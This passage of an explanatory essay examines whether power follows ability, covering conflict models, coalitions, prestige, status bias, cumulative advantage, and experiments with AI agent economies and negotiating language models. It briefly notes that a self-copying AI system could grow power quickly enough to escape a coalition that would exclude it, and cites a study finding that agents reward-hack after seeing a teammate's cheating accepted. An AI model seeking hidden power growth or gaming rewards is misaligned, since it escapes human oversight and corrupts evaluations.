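When *m* is 1, one more unit of fighting raises side 1's share by *F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂)², but it also takes a unit out of the pool, of which side 1 would have received the fraction *F*₁/(*F*₁ + *F*₂). Side 1 does best where the gain equals the loss:

*F*₂ × (100 − *F*₁ − *F*₂) = *F*₁ × (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

Side 2 faces the same equation with the two efforts swapped. Both equations can hold only if the efforts are equal. Then 100 − 2*F* = 2*F*, so each side spends 25 on fighting.

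Suppose the richer side starts with 60 units and the poorer with 40. Each spends 25 on fighting, so they produce 35 and 15. They divide the combined output of 50 equally and end with 25 each. The richer side puts its 20 extra units into production, but its opponent gets half of what they add. It could spend more on fighting, but the extra share would be worth less than the lost output.

| Starting resources | *m* | Spent on fighting | Final resources |
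|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 80 and 20 | 1 | 24.7 and 20 | 30.6 and 24.7 |
| 60 and 40 | 5 | 41.6 and 40 | 10.1 and 8.3 |
| 75 and 25 | 5 | 34.4 and 25 | 33.8 and 6.9 |

In the second row, the poorer side spends everything on fighting and still ends with more than it started with. It also spends everything on fighting in the last row, but the conflict is so decisive that the richer side's share rises from 75% to 83%, although the richer side loses more than half of what it had. High decisiveness alone isn't enough to widen the gap. In the third row, *m* is also 5, but the sides start closer together and the richer side's share falls from 60% to 55%.

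The common pool is a strong assumption. In a country with working courts, most of what a company produces is safe from its competitors, so a richer company can stay ahead by producing more. Hirshleifer thought the paradox helped explain political redistribution from rich to poor, where much of what people produce is open to dispute. It should also apply to civil wars and to companies lobbying for the same subsidy.

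Tullock's formula also has an awkward consequence. If one side spends nothing and the other spends anything at all, however little, the second side takes everything. Peace can therefore never last, because either side could win the whole prize with a tiny effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

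*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(*k* × (*F*₂ − *F*₁)))

The constant *k* measures how much a given difference in effort matters. With *k* at 0.04, a side that puts in 20 more units of effort than its opponent gets 69%, whether the efforts are 30 and 10 or 1,020 and 1,000. Tullock's formula with *m* at 1 gives that side 75% in the first case and 50.5% in the second.

With the difference formula, a side can spend nothing and still keep part of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 100 to both sides and *k* is 0.04, and neither gains by starting a fight. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%. Hirshleifer suggests using the ratio on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and don't tire, and the difference where the losers have refuges and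 the winners get exhausted. A strong actor can therefore win more completely when its rivals have nowhere to retreat.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Each member of a pair divided an endowment between production and taking a larger share of what the pair produced. When the rules favoured taking, people produced less, as predicted. Under some rules, the gap between richer and poorer players narrowed. The experiments therefore support the paradox, but only for certain kinds of conflict, as the theory implies.

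A large wealth gap can discourage the poorer side from fighting and make fighting seem unnecessary to the richer side. In *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?*, Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) had teams with unequal endowments compete. When inequality was moderate, competition made people, especially the poor, contribute more to their team. When inequality was high, competition no longer had this effect, and the rich disengaged.

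The original model also covers only a single encounter. When Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues let the same people meet repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into fighting because some groups managed to avoid it, often after much early conflict. Even in a single encounter, fighting could fall if defeated players could destroy their resources before the winner took them. Destroying what you are about to lose leaves you little worse off and makes attacking you less worthwhile.

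### Coalitions when the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn put the contest success function into the model of ruling coalitions, so that the larger coalition is more likely to win but not certain to. This makes power sharing much less stable. If two rulers have 60% and 40% of the power and *m* is 2, the stronger has a 69% chance of winning a fight. That is more than the 60% of the resources he gets in peace, so he attacks. If *m* is below 1, the weaker ruler's chance of winning is greater than his 40% share, so he attacks instead. One of the two always wants to fight unless *m* is exactly 1.

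Three rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe in the original model. If *m* is 4, the weakest ruler would still refuse to plan an attack on the strongest with the middle one. The two would win with a probability of 7⁴/(7⁴ + 5⁴), or 79%, but the weakest would then have only a 24% chance against his former ally. His overall chance would be 19%, compared with the 25% of the resources he gets in peace.

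But the 4 can attack the 5 without the 3's agreement. If the 3 then stays out, he will have to fight the winner, probably the 5, and has only a 15% chance of ending up as sole ruler. Joining the 4 raises that chance to 19%, so he joins, even though he would never have agreed to start the war.

| | Share in peace | Chance of ending up as sole ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest (3) | 25% | 19% |
| Middle (4) | 33% | 60% |
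| Strongest (5) | 42% | 21% |

Polborn and Polborn find that once fighting starts, power always ends up with one person. An initial group of three is stable only if all its members differ substantially in power and fights are neither too predictable nor too random. For simplicity, they assume that peace lasts if the person with the chance to attack doesn't take it. In reality, people may also attack because they expect someone else to soon, which would make groups of three even less stable.

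The struggle to succeed Lenin, who died in 1924, fits this version better than the original. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then broke with them and expelled them from the party leadership with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out. After getting rid of Trotsky too, he turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. In the original model, nobody joins a coalition that will later destroy him, because everyone foresees it, but at least five of Stalin's colleagues joined one. They may have miscalculated, or taken a reasonable gamble and lost.

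As Polborn and Polborn note, few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful man in the politburo, the party's ruling committee. Trotsky was far more prominent, which made him the first target. Stalin was very good at choosing whom to ally with and when. A test of administrative or military ability would probably have missed this skill, and none of these models includes it, because in them everyone is equally good at making alliances.

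### Foragers who gang up on bullies

Coalitions against the strong may be much older than states. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that some nomadic foragers do want to dominate, but their groups stay equal because everybody else combines against anyone who tries. He called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. He collected cases from ethnographies of small-scale societies around the world in which people restrained a domineering man by criticizing him, mocking him, ignoring his orders, moving away or, in extreme cases, killing him.

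Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, described both mild and severe ways that groups acted against individuals. When a hunter brought in a large animal, the others complained about how thin it was so that he wouldn't come to think of himself as a chief. One community killed a man named /Twi, who had murdered several people. One man attacked him first, and then the others joined in with poisoned arrows.

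Weapons help explain why this works. A very strong man may be able to beat two or three others bare-handed, but almost anybody can kill him with a poisoned arrow, including while he is asleep. Weapons therefore make bodily strength matter less, as if *m* had fallen, and numbers matter more.

Anthropologists disagree about how much Boehm's theory explains. Many attribute forager equality mainly to the way foragers live, because groups that move often and can't store much food have little to monopolize, and anyone who dislikes a leader can leave. The foragers of the Pacific Northwest, who lived in permanent villages and stored large amounts of salmon, had nobles and slaves. Their commoners presumably disliked being dominated too, but failed to prevent it. This suggests that coalitions work best where the strong man has no stored food to reward supporters with.

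We also can't use Boehm's sample to estimate how often such coalitions fail, because he concentrated on societies known for being egalitarian. The equality he describes is mostly among men, who had more say than women in many of these societies. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, doubt that recent nomadic foragers are a good guide to the distant past. They argue that some early societies were probably larger, more settled and more unequal.

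Even if Boehm is right, foragers don't suppress ability itself. They want good hunters to keep hunting, and a skilled man may get more respect and more say in where the camp moves next. But the others insist on sharing the meat and turn on him if he starts giving orders, so his skill gives him little control over what other people have.

### How a strong actor escapes exclusion

The simplest way to avoid being excluded is to have more power than everybody else combined. The person facing rivals with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is safe once he has more than 12, but they can exclude him while he has between 5 and 12. If his power doubles every ten years while theirs stays the same, he takes nearly 13 years to cross that range, which gives them plenty of time to notice and act. If it doubles every month, he takes about five and a half weeks. Fast or hidden growth is therefore especially valuable to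 someone whose rivals would otherwise unite. An AI system that could copy itself might cross the range quickly, if it had the chips to run the copies.

A strong actor is also safe if the others can't win without it. The party with 50 votes out of 100 can't pass anything alone, but the other two parties have only 50 between them, so every majority must include it. Unique skills can have the same effect until someone else learns them. If only one engineer can keep a city's power station running, the council will hesitate to dismiss him however overbearing he becomes, but it will also have a strong reason to train a second engineer.

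A strong actor who can be excluded may still be able to commit credibly. He could permanently give up some of his power, as the person with 10 would have to do to be acceptable at 4.5. He could also put part of it under the control of a court or another party that would use it against him if he broke his word. He loses something by doing this, and it works only if the enforcer is strong enough to act against him.

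Finally, he can use his resources to win supporters. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which players in groups of six competed for prizes. When the rules allowed patronage, the top player won almost half of the prizes on average and the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, the top player won 20% and the bottom player 13%, and winning a prize made a player less likely to win more. Inequality under patronage was less extreme than the theory predicted.

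## Ask what reputations are based on

Some people follow a strong actor without being paid because they think he is good at something. Voters, boards and investors hand over authority and money for the same reason. They all act on beliefs about competence, so control can follow competence only as closely as those beliefs do.

### Respect and fear

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguish two ways of gaining rank. A person can win deference by force or threat, which is dominance, or receive it freely from people who value their skill or knowledge, which is prestige. Many animals have dominance hierarchies, but prestige is probably unique to humans, because we learn so much by copying each other. Copying a good hunter takes less effort than working out alone how to hunt, so learners compete for good hunters' company with favours, flattery and deference. A newcomer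 who can't yet tell who hunts well can save time by noticing who everybody else defers to.

That shortcut is usually sensible, but it lets a reputation grow without new evidence of skill. Dominance doesn't depend on a reputation for skill, because a bully's victims only have to believe that he can hurt them and might do it.

In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues tested whether both routes work within the same group. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first privately ranked 15 objects, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and every member would get $5 if the ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance, with statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and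 on prestige, with statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

Ratings of dominance and prestige were unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.01. How influential the group thought a student was correlated with both, at 0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige. People liked the students they respected but did not particularly like the ones they found intimidating.

Cheng and colleagues also measured influence from behaviour, by adding up the differences between each student's private ranking and the group's final one. The average total was 38, whereas two random rankings of 15 objects would differ by about 75. On this measure, dominance and prestige each correlated with influence at only 0.17. The measure is crude, because a student with a conventional ranking would end up close to the group's without persuading anyone. But the high correlations with perceived influence may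 be inflated, because the same people rated influence, dominance and prestige. Influence ratings from outside observers who watched the videos correlated at 0.57 with dominance and 0.38 with prestige.

The dominance in this experiment was mild. The average score was 2.3 out of 7, and nobody in the room could dismiss or imprison anybody, so the results may understate what fear achieves elsewhere. The prestige ratings measured respect, and Cheng and colleagues didn't report whether the most respected students had the best private rankings. Respect formed quickly. In a second study, 59 other students watched two minutes of video clips, which is long enough to notice someone's manner but hardly long enough to find out whether their answers are right. These students' ratings of the people in the clips agreed closely with those of the original groups, with correlations of 0.79 for dominance and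 0.66 for prestige, although only twelve people appeared in the clips.

In small communities, people have years to watch each other work. Cheng and colleagues cite fieldwork by Christopher von Rueden and others among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane with high prestige tended to be better at hunting and producing food, more generous, and to have more allies. It is hard to say which came first, because good hunters attract allies, and having allies also makes a man worth listening to. In *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* (2014), von Rueden and colleagues found that the leaders Tsimane groups elected were physically strong and had more kin and exchange partners. These leaders had influence over the group's decisions but did not take a larger share of what the group produced.

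Prestige can also lead to dominance within the same career. Cheng and colleagues point out that people often win a post by showing skill, and the post then lets them reward and punish others. A manager who got her job because colleagues admired her work can still make them obey her after they stop admiring it.

### Confidence that passes for skill

In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich note that observers can mistake some signs of dominance for prestige. Confidence is an obvious source of such mistakes. Competent people often sound sure of themselves, so confidence is reasonable, if weak, evidence of ability. But when observers rely on it, people who overrate themselves benefit.

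Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion and colleagues tested whether overconfidence raises people's status in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012). In one of their studies, 242 business students marked the historical names and events they recognized on a list. Some entries, such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo", were invented. The students who claimed to recognize the most invented entries had higher status in their project groups at the end of the term. In other studies the researchers filmed people working together. Overconfident people talked more, sounded surer and looked more relaxed, and their partners took this for competence.

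In these studies, the other group members had little chance to find out how able anyone really was. A follow-up, *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, examined what happens when they do find out. Group members still viewed the overconfident people positively. Perhaps they liked having someone lively in the group, and little was at stake. A company that had lost money on a confident manager's forecasts might be less forgiving. Still, the result suggests that people may not lower their opinion of someone as soon as they see evidence of that person's real ability.

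### The same paper under two names

A reputation can also change how people judge later work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will receive more. The effect is hard to measure in ordinary data because famous scientists may write better papers.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher and his former student. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The team invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a finance journal, and each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or no author. According to an account in *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named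 Inoua.

Comparing the reviews from these three groups would have been misleading, since people who agree to review a paper because a laureate wrote it may already be inclined to judge it kindly. For the main test, Huber and colleagues therefore used only reviewers whose invitation named no author, and randomly assigned each of them one of the three versions.

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
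|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

A reader who knows nothing else about a paper is right to expect a better one from a laureate. But these reviewers had the whole text, and a journal that asks for several opinions may count the same reputation several times. Suppose an author's record triples the odds that a paper is good. If two reviewers each factor this into their verdicts, and the editor treats the verdicts as independent and factors it in again, the odds rise by a factor of 27 instead of 3.

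The gap of 42 percentage points is probably far from typical, because it comes from a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. A famous university seems to help much less than a famous name, at least when scientists rate abstracts in a survey. Status bias may be stronger in real reviewing. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Even small biases can add up when each acceptance makes the next one easier.

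### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

This process, in which an early success makes later successes more likely, is called cumulative advantage. It could in principle make almost anybody famous, but history happens only once, so we can't normally see who else might have become famous. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running the same market several times in parallel.

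They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 website visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults. A visitor could listen to a song, rate it and download it. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Each world had about 700 visitors per experiment.

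The choices of visitors who had no information about others provided a measure of quality. Quality here means what this audience would download if left alone. It doesn't measure musical merit, but it is the right standard for finding out what social influence adds.

In both experiments, downloads were distributed more unequally in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The worlds also differed in which songs succeeded, and both effects were stronger when songs were listed in order of popularity. Each song had only about 20 downloads per world, so some differences would have arisen by chance. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did.

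Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* (2007) that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had about an even chance of finishing in the top five. Anyone who studied only one of these worlds would have found a clear ranking and could easily have invented reasons for it.

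Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then reversed the popularity ranking they showed visitors, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity. Visitors also downloaded less music overall, probably because the list kept leading them to songs they didn't like.

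### Just above and just below the line

A song that an audience ignores loses only downloads, but a young scientist who is rejected early may also have less money to do the work that would earn a reputation. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied this in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), using all the review scores and decisions from a Dutch programme that awarded €2 billion in grants. They compared recent PhDs who scored just above the cut-off for an early-career grant with those who scored just below it. Reviewers can't measure promise precisely enough for such small differences to mean much, so the two groups should have been about equally able.

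Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners' later success came from the first grant letting them do better research. Having won a grant seems to have helped in itself. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for further grants less often, which gave committees fewer chances to correct earlier misjudgments of them.

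The study compares people near the line, where reviewers' scores carry the least information, so it doesn't show that the scores are worthless. It also provides little evidence about how an outstanding applicant differs from a hopeless one. But even a system that ranks applicants fairly well overall can give two equally good people very different resources for years.

### When popularity corrects itself

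A year later, one of the three researchers argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) that the popularity of a bad option usually fades, even though people influence each other. A mistake lasts only if the share of people who choose the bad option is at least as large as the share who chose it before them. Influence too weak to keep the share that high only slows the correction.

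In his example, only 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. If the next people weigh their own taste and the crowd's equally, 55% of them will choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once this second group is as large as the first, the overall share has fallen to 75%, and the people after them feel less pressure to choose it.

We can work out how long this takes. Let *q* be the share who would choose the bad option on their own, *s* its share of all choices so far, and *c* the weight people give to the crowd. The next person chooses it with probability

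(1 − *c*) × *q* + *c* × *s*

Whenever *s* is above *q* and *c* is below 1, this is less than *s*, so the share drifts down towards *q*. If *s*₀ was the share after the first *n*₀ choices, then on average the remaining error after *n* choices is roughly

*s* − *q* ≈ (*s*₀ − *q*) × (*n*₀/*n*)^(1 − *c*)

With 20 first choosers, the bad option loses its majority after about 100 choices if the weight is 0.5, and after about 78,000 if it is 0.9. If people only copy (*c* = 1), the share stays roughly where the early choices left it.

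Van de Rijt's evidence that people do not copy each other that much starts with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which most people remember as proof of conformity. Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time. When one person gave the right answer before them, this fell to 9%. A run of wrong answers would therefore have ended quickly if everyone had been a real participant. Asch's 37% is towards the high end of the results from 133 similar studies.

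Another experiment looked for herding that economists expect even among rational people. Someone secretly chooses one of two urns, one with more red balls and one with more blue. Each participant draws a ball, sees everyone's earlier guesses and guesses which urn it is. Suppose the ball's color matches the urn's majority color two thirds of the time. If the first two guesses agree, the third person should follow them whatever she draws, and so should everybody after her. The chance that the first two are both right is 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9. If they disagree, their guesses cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. One herd in five is therefore wrong, however long it gets. If 41 people guessed without seeing each other's answers, the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

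Real participants did not form lasting herds. They trusted their own draws more than the theory recommends, so their choices kept adding information and the group could recover. Van de Rijt also ran his own experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option became dominant in every trial.

Van de Rijt finds that differences between quality and popularity in the music markets were still shrinking when the trials ended. Salganik and colleagues, however, observed that inequality and unpredictability had become fairly stable, and doubted that more visitors would have changed much. Both may be right, since a correction that needs thousands of extra visitors would barely show over the last few hundred.

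Van de Rijt limits his argument to cases where popularity affects only people's opinions. In his experiments, everyone could choose the unpopular option as easily as the popular one, and it was worth just as much to them. Jobs and grants are different, because someone who doesn't get a job can't show how well she would have done it. The Dutch scientists who narrowly missed a grant were in that position. So I expect opinions about songs to correct themselves much more reliably than decisions about who controls a budget.

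### How many results a judge needs

Where people produce measurable results, judges can rely on more than each other's opinions, but one result rarely says much. Suppose that luck makes a single result vary twice as much, in SDs, as ability does. After *n* independent results, the average result correlates with ability at

√(*n* / (*n* + 4))

This is 0.45 after one result, 0.80 after seven and 0.89 after sixteen. A programmer whose code passes or fails a test several times a day can earn an accurate reputation within a week. A company head who gets one set of results a year would need seven years to reach 0.80, and most of her important decisions may take more than a year to affect those results. As with a trader's bets, more results help little if they all share the same distortion, such as a sales territory where anyone would have sold well.

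### Questions to ask about a reputation

Before treating a reputation as evidence of competence, it helps to ask four things.

- **How visible is the performance?** If judges can't tell good work from bad, they fall back on confidence, famous names and other people's opinions. A simple test is to hide the name and see whether the verdict changes, as it did for Smith and Inoua's paper.
- **How soon do errors show?** A wrong weather forecast is obvious the next day, while a bad research strategy may take ten years to fail. Somebody also has to act on the error, and rejected candidates need another chance to perform, or mistakes about them will never come to light.
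- **Do the judges see each other's verdicts?** Ten recommendations may contain only one independent opinion. A committee can reduce the problem by having members write down their scores before they talk. Ratings that AI agents give each other raise the same question, especially if the agents are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.
- **Can someone buy or fake the reputation?** Advertising and paid reviews can create popularity, and a confident manner costs nothing. A chess rating is much harder to fake, because a player has to beat opponents who are trying to win. People with a good name may also resist attempts to judge them without it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun to encourage authors to remove their names. The more prestigious the first author, the less likely the authors were to do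 so.

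## See whether stronger AI agents end up with more

Researchers can set both the abilities of artificial agents and the institutions they act in, which they have to take as they find them when they study people. They can give one agent a stronger model than another and write the rules for who gets money or the right to act. The earliest of these experiments used very simple programs, and since 2025 several groups have run them with language models.

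### Programs that bought the right to act

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built an artificial economy of small programs, which he called the Hayek Machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek (*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum 1999). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic 2000) describes a later version that solved puzzles too long for any one program. In the main puzzle, the programs had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, and they earned a reward only when the copy was complete.

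Each program had its own wealth, and every turn began with an auction. Each program bid its estimate of what the position would be worth after its own moves, or its entire wealth if that was less. The highest bidder paid its bid to the winner of the previous auction, made its moves, and then received whatever the next winner bid. Rich programs created mutated copies of themselves, gave them starting money and took a share of their profits. Programs whose wealth fell below their starting capital disappeared.

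One solution to Rush Hour, a puzzle with sliding cars, shows how the money moved. The reward for solving it was 13.

| Program | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

Payments between programs cancel out, so the four together gained 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the opening bid of 6.75 that left the system. A newcomer could therefore get rich only by increasing the total reward or by selling to a program that paid too much, as A1198 did here. Programs that regularly overpaid went broke, so conserving money meant that in the long run newcomers could get rich only by increasing the total reward.

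Property rights mattered because they stopped programs from profiting by doing damage. One program at a time owned the whole puzzle, and only the owner could make moves or collect the reward. The owner could keep the puzzle by outbidding the other programs, which cost it nothing because it paid itself. A program that would spoil a good position had to pay more than the owner's estimate of its value, and would then lose money.

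Under these rules, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could solve stacks of at most eight. The researchers also broke the rules on purpose, and sometimes by accident. When new programs brought in outside money, or a bug created money, the population learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When taxes drained money too fast, only more or less random programs remained. When the researchers picked each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the system never solved stacks of more than six blocks, because a low bidder could now take a good position from its owner.

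Wealth followed usefulness in Hayek because the rules blocked other ways of getting rich. But usefulness meant whatever the designers chose to reward, and scores can reward cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated on their own cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

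### Useful agents that make no profit

Baum and Durdanovic had no proof that their auctions led to the best decisions. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one for a different auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. If it is worth 10 and you bid 8, you may lose to a rival who bids 9, when a bid of 10 would have won you the item for 9. If you bid 12, you may have to pay 11.

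Suppose each agent values a turn at the total reward that will follow if it acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Honest bids then always give the turn to the agent whose action is best. Agents don't know this total in advance, so Chang and colleagues let them infer it from the immediate reward and the next winner's bid. This weakens the guarantee, because honest bidding is now best only if the other agents also bid honestly.

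Another problem with charging the winner the second-highest bid is that the seller receives less than the position is worth to the buyer, so the agents that prepared a success earn too little. Chang and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a clone that bids the same amount. The two highest bids are then equal, and the seller gets the full value. But the winner pays exactly what it expects to earn, so it makes no profit. The best agent still decides what happens at each step, but it accumulates nothing because an identical copy would do the job at the same price. Ability has to be scarce to make its owner rich, so a model that every competitor can rent may be extremely useful without giving any of them an advantage.

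In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Hayek with language models. Their agents all ran the same model and differed only in their instructions, tools and fixed bids. A new agent bid slightly more than its highest rival, so it always won its first auction and was tried at least once. After that it had to earn enough to cover a regular rent. The system replaced bankrupt agents with corrected versions and copied the instructions of rich ones with small changes.

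In a test on questions about company filings, each agent could use only one of four tools. The economy answered 52.5% correctly on average, compared with 45% for a single agent that had all four. Its accuracy fell to 48% without auctions for turns, 33.5% without copying rich agents, and 26% without replacing bankrupt ones. Copying and replacing agents evidently mattered more than the auctions.

In mathematics, the economy's average accuracy was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent. Qi and colleagues report that the economy's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57%, but 57% was the best run.

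To test whether a better-equipped agent would take over, Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all four tools to the economy of specialists. The generalist multiplied briefly, then its numbers fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers think the specialists won because they had sharper instructions. The generalist had more tools but ran on the same model, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if one agent were much more intelligent than the rest.

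### A pecking order among equals

Agents can also form a hierarchy when they are equally able. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six programs to play Chicken, a two-player game in which each player either pushes or yields. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one pushes, it gets 5 and the other loses 2. If both push, each loses 10. The programs played in random pairs and saw only their opponent's identification number.

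If the opponent pushes with probability *p*, pushing earns 5 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* on average, and yielding earns −2 × *p*. Pushing is better only when *p* is below 5/13, or about 38%. Once one program happened to push more often than that, the other did best to yield, which raised the first program's payoff from pushing. Chance differences early in training could therefore determine which program dominated.

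Rachum and colleagues repeated the training 300 times with the same learning algorithm and got 248 different hierarchies. Most ranked the six programs in a single order from top to bottom, and there are 720 possible orders. Picking among these at random 300 times would be expected to produce about 250 different hierarchies, almost exactly what they found.

The hierarchy could persist after most of its members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues put two trained programs into a group with four untrained ones, which took over the numbers of former members. The newcomers reproduced a median of 80% of the old relations among those four numbers, where chance would give 50%. When a newcomer pushed against a trained superior, the superior usually pushed back, and both lost 10. Rank thus belonged to the number rather than to the program using it. When Rachum and colleagues scrambled the numbers so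 that programs could not recognize their opponents, the hierarchies weakened.

These programs had no differences in skill that could have changed the ranking, so we don't know how much better a newcomer would have to be to overturn it. But as in the song markets, a stable ranking in a single group doesn't necessarily reflect ability.

### Claude trades for Anthropic's staff

The best evidence on how language models of unequal ability trade real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got $100 to spend, and AI agents then traded for them in the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

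Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees later handed over the goods that their agents had sold. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000.

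Models were assigned at random, so the differences in results are causal, unlike those in most comparisons between more and less able people. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus may have gotten better prices partly by finding better opportunities rather than by bargaining harder.

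In the real market, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, the better prices would be worth about $14 per person, a noticeable gain on sales of roughly $60. But much of that gain comes from the people they trade with, so it would largely disappear if everyone upgraded.

People with the weaker model hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. But participants could compare the results of all four markets, while a customer in ordinary life sees only one, which makes a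 poor deal even harder to spot.

Telling Claude to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the number of sales. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

### Strong models that bargain badly

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that weaker models cost their users money. They had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the product's estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. As a baseline, they had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, play both sides. They then replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weaker model.

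Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more than the baseline, and weaker sellers accepted 7–14% less. A 14% discount would take almost half the profit of a seller whose costs are 70% of the price. However, expensive property dominates these figures, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the wider tests. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's model altered it by at most 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller.

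A larger experiment suggests that the outcome doesn't depend only on which model is stronger. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total price of a delivery, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

More capable models created more value. The top models achieved 98.9% of the combined profit available to both sides, compared with 91% for the weakest group. Models in the weakest group agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did.

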